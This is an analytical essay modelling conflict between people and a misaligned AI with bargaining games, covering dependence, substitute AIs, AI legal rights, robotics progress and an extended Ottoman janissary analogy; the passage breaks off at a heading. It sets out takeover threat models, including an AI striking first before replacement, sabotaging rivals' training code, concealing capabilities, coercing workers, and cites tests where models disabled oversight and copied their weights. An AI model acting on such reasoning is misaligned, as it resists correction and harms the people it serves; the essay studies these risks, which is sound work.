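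A critic replies that even if Barnett is right that the AI would negotiate, the settlement could leave people worse off than they are now, because the AI would never give them more resources than it would take to get rid of them. Barnett has suggested that people might live well on as little as 0.01% of all resources. This looks far too low, at least in the early years. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take about 4% of the world's land, and farming currently uses 44% of all habitable land.

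The model gives a similar result. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and fighting reduced its payoff by 0.1, fighting would be worth 9.4 to it, and people could get at most 0.6, or 6% of output in every period. Total output would have to grow almost seventeenfold before this share was worth as much as everything people have today. So trade may give an AI a reason not to fight, but it would secure a good life for people only if the economy grew enormously or they kept some real power to resist.

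### When people are building a substitute

The discussion so far has assumed that each side's chance of winning stays the same. If it changes, the two sides may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but one cannot trust the other to keep it once power shifts. Fearon argues that a declining side can go to war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" when its rival is stronger.

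Suppose the AI would win 30% of the time if it fought now, but people are building substitutes that will cut this to 5% from the next period on. As before, fighting now is worth 2.9 to the AI. To prevent it, people could offer the AI all of this period's output, which is worth 1. From the next period on they would be much stronger, and fighting would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 = 9.45 to them. They would therefore concede at most 10 − 9.45 = 0.55. Since the AI would have to wait a period for this, it is worth only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 today. The best peaceful offer is worth

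1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.05) = 1.495,

or about half of what the AI expects from fighting. So it strikes, even though both sides understand the situation perfectly and the fight will destroy output that they could have shared. People could promise more. To match the value of fighting, they would have to promise the AI 21% of output in every later period, but once the substitutes worked, they would rather fight than hand over more than 5.5%. The AI can foresee this.

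A reader argued to Barnett that a misaligned AI with an advantage over people might use it quickly, suspecting that the advantage was temporary because people were getting better at building AIs that shared human aims. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and thought the argument much stronger than the others for a violent takeover.

In this example, the AI would accept the offer if it stood to lose more than about 1.5 periods' output by fighting, perhaps because it needed human workers to keep its data centres running. Lasting dependence could also help keep the peace. If people would still lose 1.6 periods' output in a fight after the substitutes arrived, they would be willing to concede enough to satisfy the AI. But dependence only sets the most that people would concede. If they bargained hard, they could concede much less, and an AI that expected this would still strike.

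Slower replacement would also help. Suppose the AI's chance of winning fell from 30% to 22.5%, then to 14%, then to 5%. People could now keep the peace in each period by giving the AI a share of that period's output, although the share would have to be between 94% and 98% in three consecutive periods. Powell and Goldstein both regard large, rapid shifts in power as the most dangerous, which is consistent with this example. A sudden announcement that a complete substitute will be ready next month is riskier than a gradual transfer of work to other systems.

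### When dependence is deepening

Now suppose that nobody is building substitutes, and that businesses and armed forces keep giving the AI more to do. Its chance of winning will rise from 30% to 80% in the next period, so people's chance will fall from 70% to 20%. Let *c* be what a fight costs people. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − *c* = 7 − *c* to them. The most the AI could offer is to let them keep all of this period's output and then to concede as much as it would rather give up than fight. By then, fighting would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 = 7.9 to the AI, so it would concede at most 2.1. The best peaceful outcome for people is worth

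1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.1) = 2.89.

They therefore do better to fight now if 7 − *c* > 2.89, which means *c* < 4.11. They would have a reason to wait only if they would lose more than about 4.1 periods' whole output by fighting. This threshold would rise to 6 if the AI later drove the hardest possible bargain and left them with nothing after the first period. The AI could do this because people who stood to lose that much in a fight, with a 20% chance of winning, could not credibly threaten one.

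If a period is a year, dependence protects the AI here only if losing it would cost people more than four years of world output. A severe recession would be far too small a loss, as it would be under the break-even rule.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States went to war, in Fearon's account, partly to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could exploit American dependence on oil. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because America could still buy oil elsewhere while it fought. But people who see that they will soon depend on an AI may likewise decide to act against it while they still have alternatives.

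People may not see the danger in time. The writer Thane Ruthenis expects a capable AI to keep its intentions in doubt and to make sure that shutting it down would always do obvious harm. It would have an innocent explanation for every increase in its power, and it would do favours for political movements, companies or foreign governments that could defend it. Ruthenis thinks that societies act very differently at 90% confidence than at 99%, and that people would settle for cautious half-measures while any doubt remained.

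The example can include this doubt. Let *r* be the probability people give to the AI being misaligned and ready to exploit its future power. If it is harmless, it lets them shut it down, and they lose only *c*. Fighting is then worth 10 − 3*r* − *c* on average, while leaving the AI alone is worth 10 − 7.11*r*. Fighting pays if

*r* > *c* / 4.11.

If a shutdown would lose one period's output, people should shut the AI down once they think it is 24% likely to be misaligned. If it would lose three periods' output, they should wait until they are 73% sure. An AI could therefore protect itself by making people more dependent on it, less suspicious of it, or both. A single rational decision-maker would still shut it down well before being 90% sure it was misaligned. Ruthenis's prediction depends on power being divided among many people who disagree, some of whom profit from the AI.

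Striking first can also bring an advantage. Suppose the AI would win 40% of the time if it struck first but only 10% if people did. The difference is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so no deal can hold unless the two sides' combined losses from the fight itself would be at least 3. Dependence helps a deal hold by adding to those losses. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. More often, it narrows the range of possible deals when other problems already make agreement hard.

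### Rights and limits that might make the deal hold

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) looks for a legal way to prevent conflict between people and misaligned AIs. At present an AI is its owner's property. If, for example, its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the AI has good reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would be hard to rely on, since people could withdraw it as AIs became more capable. A contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be no better, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue for the breach.

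Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might, for example, sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Courts could enforce a trade of that size, and both sides would gain from it. The prospect of billions more trades would give each side a reason not to destroy the other.

In their basic game, people and an AI each decide whether to attack. Another writer later extended the game by including economic dependence in the payoffs. Each pair in the table gives people's payoff first, then the AI's.

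| | Neither attacks | Only people attack | Only the AI attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | 3,000; 3,000 | 5,000; 0 | 0; 5,000 | 1,000; 1,000 |
| Moderate dependence | 3,500; 3,500 | 3,000; 0 | 0; 4,000 | 500; 500 |
| Heavy dependence | 4,000; 4,000 | 2,000; 0 | 0; 3,000 | 500; 500 |

Without dependence, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Moderate dependence changes people's incentives but not the AI's. People would rather leave a peaceful AI alone, because attacking it would cut their payoff from 3,500 to 3,000. But the AI could still raise its payoff to 4,000 by attacking. People can predict this, so they attack too.

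Peace is possible only if people and the AI depend heavily on each other, and even then each side has to trust the other. People do better to hold back as long as they think the AI is less than 80% likely to attack, and the AI does better to hold back as long as it thinks people are less than 67% likely to attack. So if people need the AI but it doesn't need them, they may attack it out of fear, even though their dependence was supposed to prevent that.

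Trading rights could increase what both sides have to lose. But an AI that expects a rival to replace it soon will expect few future trades, so the prospect of them will do little to restrain it. Property rights may be more useful here, because an AI that lost its work could live on what it had earned. In the example with substitutes, it would need 21% of output in every later period, and people would concede at most 5.5% if they cared only about power. The law would have to make people respect the AI's claim to the rest. Societies do respect the extensive property of retired people, but that may be partly because retired people can vote.

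The side that is gaining power can also limit its own gains. Fearon points out that European states which won territory sometimes let their neighbours gain some too, so that nobody had a reason to attack them. An AI whose power was growing could likewise help people keep substitutes ready. In the second example, if people would lose one period's output in a fight, they would have a reason to strike only if the AI's chance of winning was going to rise above about 45%. In the first example, people could build substitutes without provoking the AI as long as its chance of winning stayed above about 21%.

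These limits would be hard to agree on and to check. Goldstein would cap improvements in AI capabilities, but notes that some compromises would themselves shift power. Accepting an off switch would immediately weaken an AI, while permission to improve itself a little would strengthen it slightly. Checking would be hard because people could train a rival in secret and an AI could hide how capable it was.

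### What the power to train another AI changes

In the two examples, people build substitutes because they distrust the AI. Developers also train successors all the time to win customers. So even a trusted AI must expect to be replaced, unless it stays ahead of every rival or stops people from building them.

Because people can build rivals, a misaligned AI could have a motive to attack even while people depend on it. It could attack the chip factories, data centres and researchers that people need to train rivals, and leave the rest of the economy alone. It might be able to stop rivals without violence, for instance by adding faults to a competitor's training code or persuading a government to ban new models for safety reasons. The janissaries, an Ottoman army corps on which the sultans had long depended, revolted when sultans raised new troops that could replace them.

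An AI could have a motive to act against people even after they lost the ability to switch it off. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would want to stop people from building a second one that could compete with it, even if people themselves posed no threat. If they are right, a very powerful AI could not make itself safe just by making people dependent on it. It would also need to take away their ability to do AI research, or supervise that research closely enough to stop them from building anything it didn't want.

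### Why people might not bother to build a better one

In the discussion under Ruthenis's essay, a reader asked Barnett why people who saw AIs gaining money and power wouldn't train competitors that did the same work without taking a share. Barnett expects them to try at first. But he doubts that anyone can build an AI that shares human aims perfectly, and he thinks people will eventually lose patience and accept AIs that seek a little power for themselves, because the benefits would be enormous and the loss of control would be slow. Later, AIs might become legal persons, and in that case replacing one would violate its rights. People could still build competitors, but these would only lower the older AI's wages and bargaining power.

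The reader was more hopeful about building AIs that leave people in charge, and thought that AIs which mostly shared human aims could help improve their successors. People would then lose some control once, rather than a little more with each generation. The reader also expected governments to refuse to let very powerful systems develop outside their control. Competition among AIs that anyone could copy would push their earnings down to the cost of the computers they ran on, making it hard for them to build up wealth.

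Barnett's argument is plausible for AIs whose faults are mild and well known. People put up with employees and companies that pursue their own interests, and they might treat such AIs the same way. The argument is much less convincing for an AI that people believe may kill or permanently subdue them. Even when people tolerate an AI's faults, this protects it only until customers find a better one. Barnett describes a world in which people stay dependent on AI as a whole and slowly lose control to a succession of models, each of which can still be replaced.

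### When rivals fail as a check

A rival AI doesn't help if it has the same fault as the first, and variants of a single underlying model almost certainly would. Suppose there are three AIs, each with a 10% chance of being secretly misaligned. If these chances are independent, all three are misaligned 0.1% of the time. If half of each AI's risk comes from a training method they share, all three are misaligned about 5% of the time, which is fifty times as often. An AI that people build to hunt down another could also share its fault. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has studied using such an AI as a last resort.

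The AIs might also work together. Barnett doubts that they will do so easily, because AIs with different training would have different aims, and even identical copies might each care about their own interests. He expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, which would give people time to notice. Goldstein suggests making coordination harder by building AIs with very different designs. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate.

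AIs wouldn't have to be allies to leave people worse off. Spain conquered much of the Americas while competing with England, and colonial armies often included local allies who had their own reasons to fight. A misaligned rival might help people remove the first AI and then demand its place. People would still gain something from the competition, because the AIs would have to compete to offer them better terms. People would lose that advantage if the AIs agreed to divide the work or if one of them won. An AI might also oppose a competitor's shutdown because it didn't want people to get used to shutting AIs down.

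The check is weakest if the first AI helps to build its replacement. Developers use AI to write code, produce training data and test new models, so a misaligned AI could give its successor the same aims, weaken it or hide its faults. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which older models learned that models with different goals would replace them. Some of the older models introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight, or copied what they believed to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) to another server. Researchers staged these situations, and the models were far less capable than today's, so the tests show only that such behaviour is possible.

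A developer who wanted an independent rival would have to keep the suspect AI away from the rival's data, code and tests. People or a less capable AI would have to do that work instead, which would take longer. Until the rival was ready, people would still depend on the suspect AI, and it might well discover the project.

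## How far an AI would itself depend on people

In the first bargaining example, the AI lost only a tenth of one period's output by fighting. An AI that cannot keep its own computers running would lose far more. If people repair its power lines and make its chips, an attack that killed them could destroy the AI too. It would then have a reason not to attack even if people could not switch it off.

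### How killing everyone could doom the AI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that people and a powerful AI could both lose a conflict, because the AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. It was replying to Yudkowsky, who once wrote that losing such a conflict looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. People run the power plants that supply the AI's electricity, and other people make the countless plant parts that break and need replacing. The AI's chips last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, and only a few firms, scattered around the world, can carry out each step. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten and learned on the job from experienced colleagues, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

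An AI that waited until after the attack to work all this out couldn't be confident of succeeding, because it would be staking its future on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk but not remove it, because repairing a transformer, for example, also takes knowledge that most people don't have.

If the AI practised people's jobs first, they would have a better chance of noticing. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to tell whether a superintelligence is making chips or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its aims. The AI could instead force or persuade skilled workers to serve it until it had learned their jobs. But it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, in many countries, which is harder to get than that of a small, hand-picked group.

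AI Impacts grants that an AI might also not care whether it survived, and notes that some people kill others and then themselves. But the usual argument for why an AI would kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, which would also give it a reason to survive.

One reader fairly objected that this reasoning leaves out obvious partial solutions that an AI working on the problem would look for. The AI wouldn't need every skill on the first day. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half of them will still work three years after the last factory closes, and the AI could run on fewer while it learned to make more. Electricity is more urgent, because an unattended grid could fail within days. But solar panels can work for decades with little care, and installing them at a data centre wouldn't raise suspicion. An AI with a few solar-powered data centres and some robots would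 have much less to test in advance.

The argument also applies only to attacks that would kill nearly everyone. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, points out in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for physical work. Needing workers would therefore give an AI much more reason to keep people alive than to leave them free.

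### What a grasping AI would leave people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models how an AI would treat people it controlled. The AI gives no weight to human welfare, wants as many resources as it can get, and chooses the most efficient way to get them. In the central case, people can neither punish it nor escape. It still values what they produce, because it has better uses for its own computing power than routine production.

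People who expect to be robbed of everything will produce less. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, and *s* what it gets in each later period, after people have lost their reason to produce much. Let *T* be what it gets in every period if it takes only part, which Thompson calls taxation. The model assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*. Finally, let *δ* be the value the AI puts on the next period relative to this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. Taxing people forever is worth *T* / (1 − *δ*) to the AI, and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*). So it does at least as well by taxing if

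*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right side is the extra amount it could grab today. The left side is the output it would lose later, discounted because that loss comes in the future.

Suppose people produce 100 per period, and the AI can either take all of it once and get 10 per period after that, or tax people 40 every period. It will choose to tax if *δ*, the value it places on the next period relative to this one, is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. If *δ* is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 to the AI and taking everything is worth 190. If *δ* is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110, so it takes everything.

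Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Some researchers want to train AIs to care only about the short term, so that they don't seek power or resist shutdown. In this model, such training could backfire, because an impatient AI that became powerful anyway would be the most destructive kind.

Two variations protect people in other ways. If people can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory, the local AI has to demand less. If an AI has only one chance to take what people have, they can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance, and a fairly patient AI will pay. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor leave.

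This is only limited reassurance, because the model doesn't determine how much of their output people keep. If they would go on producing 100 units while keeping only 10, the AI would take 90. Thompson accepts that the model also describes slavery, and expects a patient AI to provide food, health care and education if doing so raises output enough. The history of slavery suggests that this could mean providing very little. Many planters in the Caribbean sugar colonies worked enslaved people to death because they thought buying replacements was cheaper than keeping them alive.

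Suppose the AI could seize people's mines and factories and have robots run them instead of people. If this brought in 30 per period instead of 10, the AI would choose taxation only if *δ* were at least 0.86. If it brought in 40 or more, people would not be protected however patient the AI was, because it would lose nothing later by taking everything today. Thompson's assumption that *T* is greater than *s* rules out this last case.

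Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs no human inputs. It would have little reason to steal from people, but it could still harm them through side effects such as pollution. People might pay it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. This reply is weak because an AI that can do without human labour can still want the land, metals and energy that people own, and people can bribe it only with something that it wants and cannot simply take.

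### What robots can do, and what people still do

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and multiply if everyone died. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how fast that number will fall, which depends largely on robots.

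In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots' arms and hands. The company tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96% of the time at picking up loose metal brackets and sorting them into containers. Apptronik's chief executive said performance had fallen only slightly when the robots moved to the real line. However, 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) notes that the companies did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

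Results on other tasks were uneven, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The success rate rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

A robot with a 96% success rate gets one bracket in 25 wrong, and somebody has to fix it. Errors matter more in long jobs. If a repair has twenty steps and the robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it will complete only 44% of repairs without a mistake. To complete 98% without a mistake, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Robots can often try again after a mistake, but a wrong move inside a chip-making machine or a high-voltage switch may do damage that a second attempt can't undo.

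Chip making still relies on what people know. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Lee assumes the plants have already automated most routine tasks, so the work left for people includes repairing machines.

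In power and communications, people still run the plants and make repairs over enormous areas. They climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99% of such a job and still need a person nearby for the rest. Robots also need repairs. Lee points out that a robot is uneconomical if an elbow motor wears out every week, whereas a human body can work for decades.

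Cotra nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that AI will become self-sufficient within ten years. Companies are short of chips, so they would profit from training AIs on the specialists' unwritten knowledge, and Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra expects AI to outperform the best experts at all remote work by the early 2030s, and that physical automation could follow within a year or two. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years below 10%, with a median estimate of fifty years. The toolbox result supports Cotra's view, since a better model turned complete failure into near-complete success. But success rates don't measure cost or durability, which are Lee's concerns, and sorting brackets is much easier than maintaining a power station.

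### When the AI's need falls and people's need rises

In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of AI production into stages, counting chips, power plants and everything else that AI runs on as part of that production. Before *adequacy*, removing people would stop production altogether. At adequacy, machines can barely keep production going without people. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow production more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, production would speed up if the people left.

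Two sides can each be nearly indispensable to the other. If farmers lost their machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%, but without farmers the machines would produce nothing. While people and an AI need each other this much, both have good reason not to act against the other. But the AI's need for people will fall as robots improve, while people's need for the AI may rise in the way *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the change.

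| Stage of AI production | Output the AI loses without people | Output people lose without AI | Who has reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100% | 20% | Mainly the AI |
| Adequacy | 90% | 60% | Both |
| Parity | 50% | 80% | Both, but people more |
| Supremacy | None | 95% | Only people |

A patient AI might stop holding back long before it reaches supremacy. Suppose a first strike at adequacy would cut its output by 90% for ten years, followed by a full recovery. The AI would lose 59% of the value it expects from the future if it values each year at 90% of the one before, but less than 9% if it values each year at 99% of the one before. In Thompson's model, patience protects people only because output never recovers after the AI takes everything.

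Automation also weakens the AI Impacts argument that people would notice an AI practising. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. An AI would then practise openly, and its customers would pay for it. Cotra also expects a period in which nobody can be sure whether the AIs could manage without people, so people might still believe an AI needed them when it no longer did.

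An AI that needed fewer workers could also force or persuade them more easily. Cotra warns that an AI that needs only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, could rely on coerced workers or willing defectors. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher for a long time. Lee believes that even an AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces would need tens of millions of them, because the jobs are spread across the world.

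### Needing people and being safe from them

A misaligned AI may refrain from attacking people either because it needs them or because it is safe from them. An AI that needs its technicians has a reason not to attack even while people are building a rival AI, although it might risk an attack if it were certain to be shut down anyway. It loses that reason once robots can do the technicians' work, however much people depend on the AI.

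If people depend on an AI too much to shut it down, it has no need to attack them in self-defence, whether or not it depends on them. That protection ends once people have a substitute for the AI, even if robots have not improved. Even while the protection lasts, the AI might attack people to take their land and energy.

The two explanations call for different precautions. Keeping people in charge of repairing the grid and the chip plants would prolong the AI's need for them. Preparing substitutes for the AI would end its protection from being shut down, which could provoke it to strike first. That risk is lower while the AI would fail without its technicians. If a country waited to prepare substitutes until robots ran its power stations, it would be threatening an AI that could survive a war.

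## The Ottoman janissaries

The janissaries were infantry who served the Ottoman sultans for more than four and a half centuries. The sultans came to both need and fear them, and two sultans built new forces to replace them. The first, Selim III, lost his throne to a revolt in May 1807. The second, his cousin Mahmud II, destroyed the corps in June 1826, and just over three years later the empire had lost a war with Russia. This is only an analogy, since soldiers are not software, but it is an unusually full record of how a ruler removed a force the state relied on and of the harm that resulted.

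### How the sultans came to depend on them

The early janissaries were mostly boys whom officials took from Christian families in the Balkans and Anatolia. A decree of the early 16th century called for one boy from every forty households. *The Grand Strategy of the Ottoman Empire, 1826-1841* (Şimşek, 2015) describes how the boys worked on farms, learned Turkish and became Muslims before they joined the corps. For about two hundred years, most janissaries lived in barracks, trained constantly and had few ties to anyone but the dynasty.

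This system could not supply enough men for the longer wars that began around 1600, and it died out in the early 1700s. According to Sunar's *The Janissaries as the Locus of Opposition* (2007), the janissaries had settled in the towns by the end of that century, and growing numbers worked in crafts, commerce and farming. People bought and sold janissary pay tickets as investments. The state was paying 114,497 people as janissaries in 1811, but in the years before 1807 it had counted only about 10,000 as active. During a war with Russia in 1791, the government wanted 30,000 men from its salaried troops. The janissaries replied that only 6,000 could go, and according to a later report, no more than 1,000 would reach the front.

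The janissaries remained dangerous at home. In *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions*, Aysel Yıldız counts about 19 uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1826. Most of the participants came from the janissaries and the other old corps, and six of the uprisings removed a sultan.

Two things protected the janissaries. The empire depended on them as soldiers, and they could kill a sultan who crossed them, which is closer to what Sourbut calls defence. As fewer of them turned up to fight, fear of them came to protect the corps more than the empire's need for soldiers did.

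### Selim III builds a separate army

After the empire lost another war to Russia in 1792, Selim III kept the janissaries and raised a second army, the New Order, beside them. It had European drill, foreign instructors and its own treasury, and by 1806 it had 25,000 men on its rolls. It was expensive, and the taxes that paid for it were unpopular. Local leaders in the Balkans refused to let Selim recruit or station troops there.

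*The New Order and Its Enemies* (Ustun, 2013) argues that people resisted the reforms because the reforms threatened their interests. For example, the government wanted each janissary to hold only one pay ticket, which would have hurt anyone who had collected several. Older histories instead treat the conflict as a clash between reformers and religious reactionaries.

On 25 May 1807, auxiliary troops in the forts along the Bosphorus heard a rumour that they would have to wear New Order uniforms. They killed a commander and marched on the city, and janissaries, artillerymen and civilians joined them. Selim abolished his new army and let the rebels kill eleven statesmen. They then demanded that he give up the throne, and by 29 May his cousin Mustafa IV was sultan. Only 15 people died, according to *Istanbul During the Events of 1807 and 1808*, part of the online city history İstanbul Tarihi.

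Selim had a substitute for the janissaries in the New Order regiments, but those in the capital stayed idle throughout the revolt. By abolishing the regiments, he gave up the one force that might have defended him. This didn't solve the commitment problem, because the rebels still had no reason to trust that he wouldn't rebuild the force later.

### A sultan with no substitute

In July 1808 a provincial strongman, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, marched on Istanbul to restore Selim. Mustafa IV ordered Selim and Mahmud killed, which would have left him the only male in the dynasty. The executioners killed Selim, but Mahmud escaped and took the throne. With Alemdar's help he began raising another new corps.

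The janissaries rebelled that November, killed Alemdar and besieged the palace. Mahmud fought back with 4,000 to 5,000 men and had warships shell the city. Şimşek puts the rebel dead at 4,000 to 5,000 and the dead among Mahmud's new troops at 150 to 600. İstanbul Tarihi gives an estimate of 15,000 deaths in all but calls it somewhat exaggerated. Mahmud eventually agreed to a truce and gave up the new corps.

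Mahmud kept his throne partly because he had ordered Mustafa's death during the fighting. That left him as the dynasty's last male, so the janissaries had nobody to replace him with. *Chasing Janissary Ghosts* (Sunar 2022) describes how they mocked him on street posters, pressed him to father a son, and did not hide that they meant to replace him when the time came. For a while, the two sides put up with each other because neither could replace the other, and Mahmud used that time better than the janissaries did.

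### Eighteen years of preparation

The artillery had sided with the janissaries in 1808. After peace with Russia in 1812, Mahmud enlarged it and improved its pay, and by 1826 it had 14,400 men on its rolls, including the corps that moved the guns. He broke the power of most provincial leaders. According to one later account, he dismissed the best janissary officers, befriended them, and left the stupid ones in command. In November 1825 he appointed a new head of the religious establishment, who he thought would help him manage the clergy.

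Progress was uneven. In 1815 janissary officers captured a commander who had been arresting and executing their colleagues on the palace's orders. They killed the commander when Mahmud refused to dismiss him, and Mahmud backed down. In 1821 Mahmud had to let janissary officers attend the imperial council, and they blocked his plan to introduce European tactics.

Historians disagree about when Mahmud II decided to destroy the corps. Stanford Shaw thinks he was preparing for it from 1808, while Howard Reed thinks he concentrated on it only from the end of 1822. Şimşek leaves the question open, because anyone discussing such a plan would have avoided writing it down.

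In May 1826 Mahmud proposed that each of the 51 janissary companies in the capital supply 150 men for new musketeer units, which would total 8,109 with their officers. Unlike the rival force Selim had built, these units would recruit from inside the corps. Officials described the drill as Egyptian, and therefore Muslim, to avoid the charge of copying Christians. About 140 janissary officers signed the agreement. If the corps complied, Mahmud would get a trained force, and if it rebelled, he would have legal and religious grounds to attack. Sunar writes that the janissaries were "politically and legally surrounded" before they realised it.

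Drill began on 12 June, and the janissaries rebelled two nights later. On 15 June the religious scholars ruled that it was lawful to fight them, and Mahmud brought out the Prophet's banner to rally the city. His gunners broke down the barracks gate and set the buildings on fire. A contemporary chronicler put the attacking force at more than 10,000. Şimşek thinks they faced about 3,000 janissaries, whose last stand took less than an hour.

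Nobody knows how many people died, partly because the executions continued after the battle.

| Who gave the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Esad Efendi, the sultan's official historian | About 1,000 in Istanbul |
| An Ottoman official, probably Ahmed Vefik, some thirty years later | Few in the fighting, about 800 executed |
| Howard Reed, a modern historian | 2,000 to 3,000 in the barracks |
| Stratford Canning, the British ambassador | 6,000 executed, besides those who died in the barracks; in another report, 8,000 in total |
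| Robert Walsh, the British embassy's chaplain | First 20,000, later 700 or 800 |

The encyclopedia entry *Vaka-I Hayriye* calls 6,000 deaths a conservative figure, but other estimates are lower. Even 1,000 deaths would have been about one in seventy of the city's Muslim men. The government also exiled perhaps 20,000 people.

### Why Mahmud succeeded where Selim failed

Mahmud was more willing than Selim to use force, but this can't fully explain his success in 1826, because he had also fought hard in 1808 and got only a truce. By 1826 he had won over the artillery and the senior clergy, and some 3,500 theology students reportedly answered his call to arms. In 1807, by contrast, part of the clergy and some of Selim's own officials had helped to overthrow Selim.

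Secrecy probably also helped. Selim's new army drilled in public for over a decade, so everyone whose position it threatened had time to organise. Mahmud strengthened an artillery corps that already existed, which looked much less like a plan to replace the janissaries.

A better substitute is a less likely explanation for Mahmud's success, since Selim had 25,000 trained men and Mahmud's new musketeers had been drilling for three days. Mahmud had enough guns and men to defeat the janissaries in Istanbul, but not an army that could replace them against Russia. In the break-even rule's terms, he had spent years raising *q*, the chance that removing the corps would work, and had done much less to lower *C*, the loss from doing without it.

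The corps's declining value in war made that loss easier to accept. Şimşek disputes the later charge by Mahmud's chroniclers that the janissaries were cowards. In 1811 nearly 8,000 Ottoman soldiers, probably most of them janissaries, died in an offensive to retake fortresses on the Danube. An irregular cavalryman who fought in Greece in the 1820s, and who once clashed with the janissaries over loot, described them charging Greek positions even when outnumbered. The government's real complaints were that too few janissaries came to fight, and that those who came bargained over their terms and disobeyed orders.

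Even so, the need for troops seems to have protected the janissaries for a few years. Sunar thinks the Greek revolt of 1821 delayed Mahmud's plans, and that Mahmud acted in 1826 because he believed Egyptian troops had put the revolt down. Those troops belonged to Mehmed Ali, the governor of Egypt, who had trained them in the European style. Mahmud was therefore relying on a substitute he did not control.

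Mahmud was also readier to act because he personally faced much of the danger of leaving the janissaries alone. They had helped to depose one sultan and had besieged Mahmud in his palace. Much of the harm from a weaker army, however, would fall on soldiers and people in the border provinces.

### What the empire lost

The janissaries had also policed Istanbul, so residents had to keep a night watch for two weeks until new recruits took over. Replacing them as soldiers took far longer. Mahmud reviewed the new army's first regiment, of 1,527 men, on 20 June 1826, but the army was still too small and poorly trained for a major war when one came two years later.

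By then the substitute troops from Egypt were gone. In October 1827 British, French and Russian ships destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino, in Greece. Mehmed Ali then made a separate deal and withdrew his troops. He advised Mahmud to enlarge his army before fighting anyone, but Mahmud repudiated a treaty with Russia and closed the straits to foreign ships. Russia invaded in May 1828 and managed to deploy about 115,000 men in the Balkans.

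The Ottomans defended their fortresses stubbornly that year, but their main army collapsed at Külefçe on 11 June 1829. Edirne, on the road to Istanbul, surrendered without a fight on 20 August. In the peace treaty that September, Mahmud accepted Russian control of the eastern Black Sea coast, Greek independence and a huge indemnity.

The destruction of the janissaries explains only part of this defeat. The empire had also lost its fleet and spent years fighting in Greece, and it had lost earlier wars to Russia even with the janissaries in its army. But Mahmud went to war before his replacement army was ready, and it was still not good enough in December 1832, when Mehmed Ali's army crushed his forces near Konya. Mahmud had to accept some 14,000 Russian soldiers to protect his capital. Mehmed Ali had been an ally whose troops made it easier to remove the janissaries, and he then became the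 next threat. A rival AI that helped people remove a misaligned one might also become a threat.

Mahmud also could not be sure that he had got rid of the janissaries. His government needed soldiers quickly, so it let former members of the corps join the new army. In October 1826 the government arrested 29 people, eight of them soldiers in that army, for allegedly plotting to revive the corps, and it expelled about 800 others from Istanbul. Sunar finds no substantial basis for this plot or the others that officials claimed to have uncovered up to 1830.

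### Where the analogy breaks

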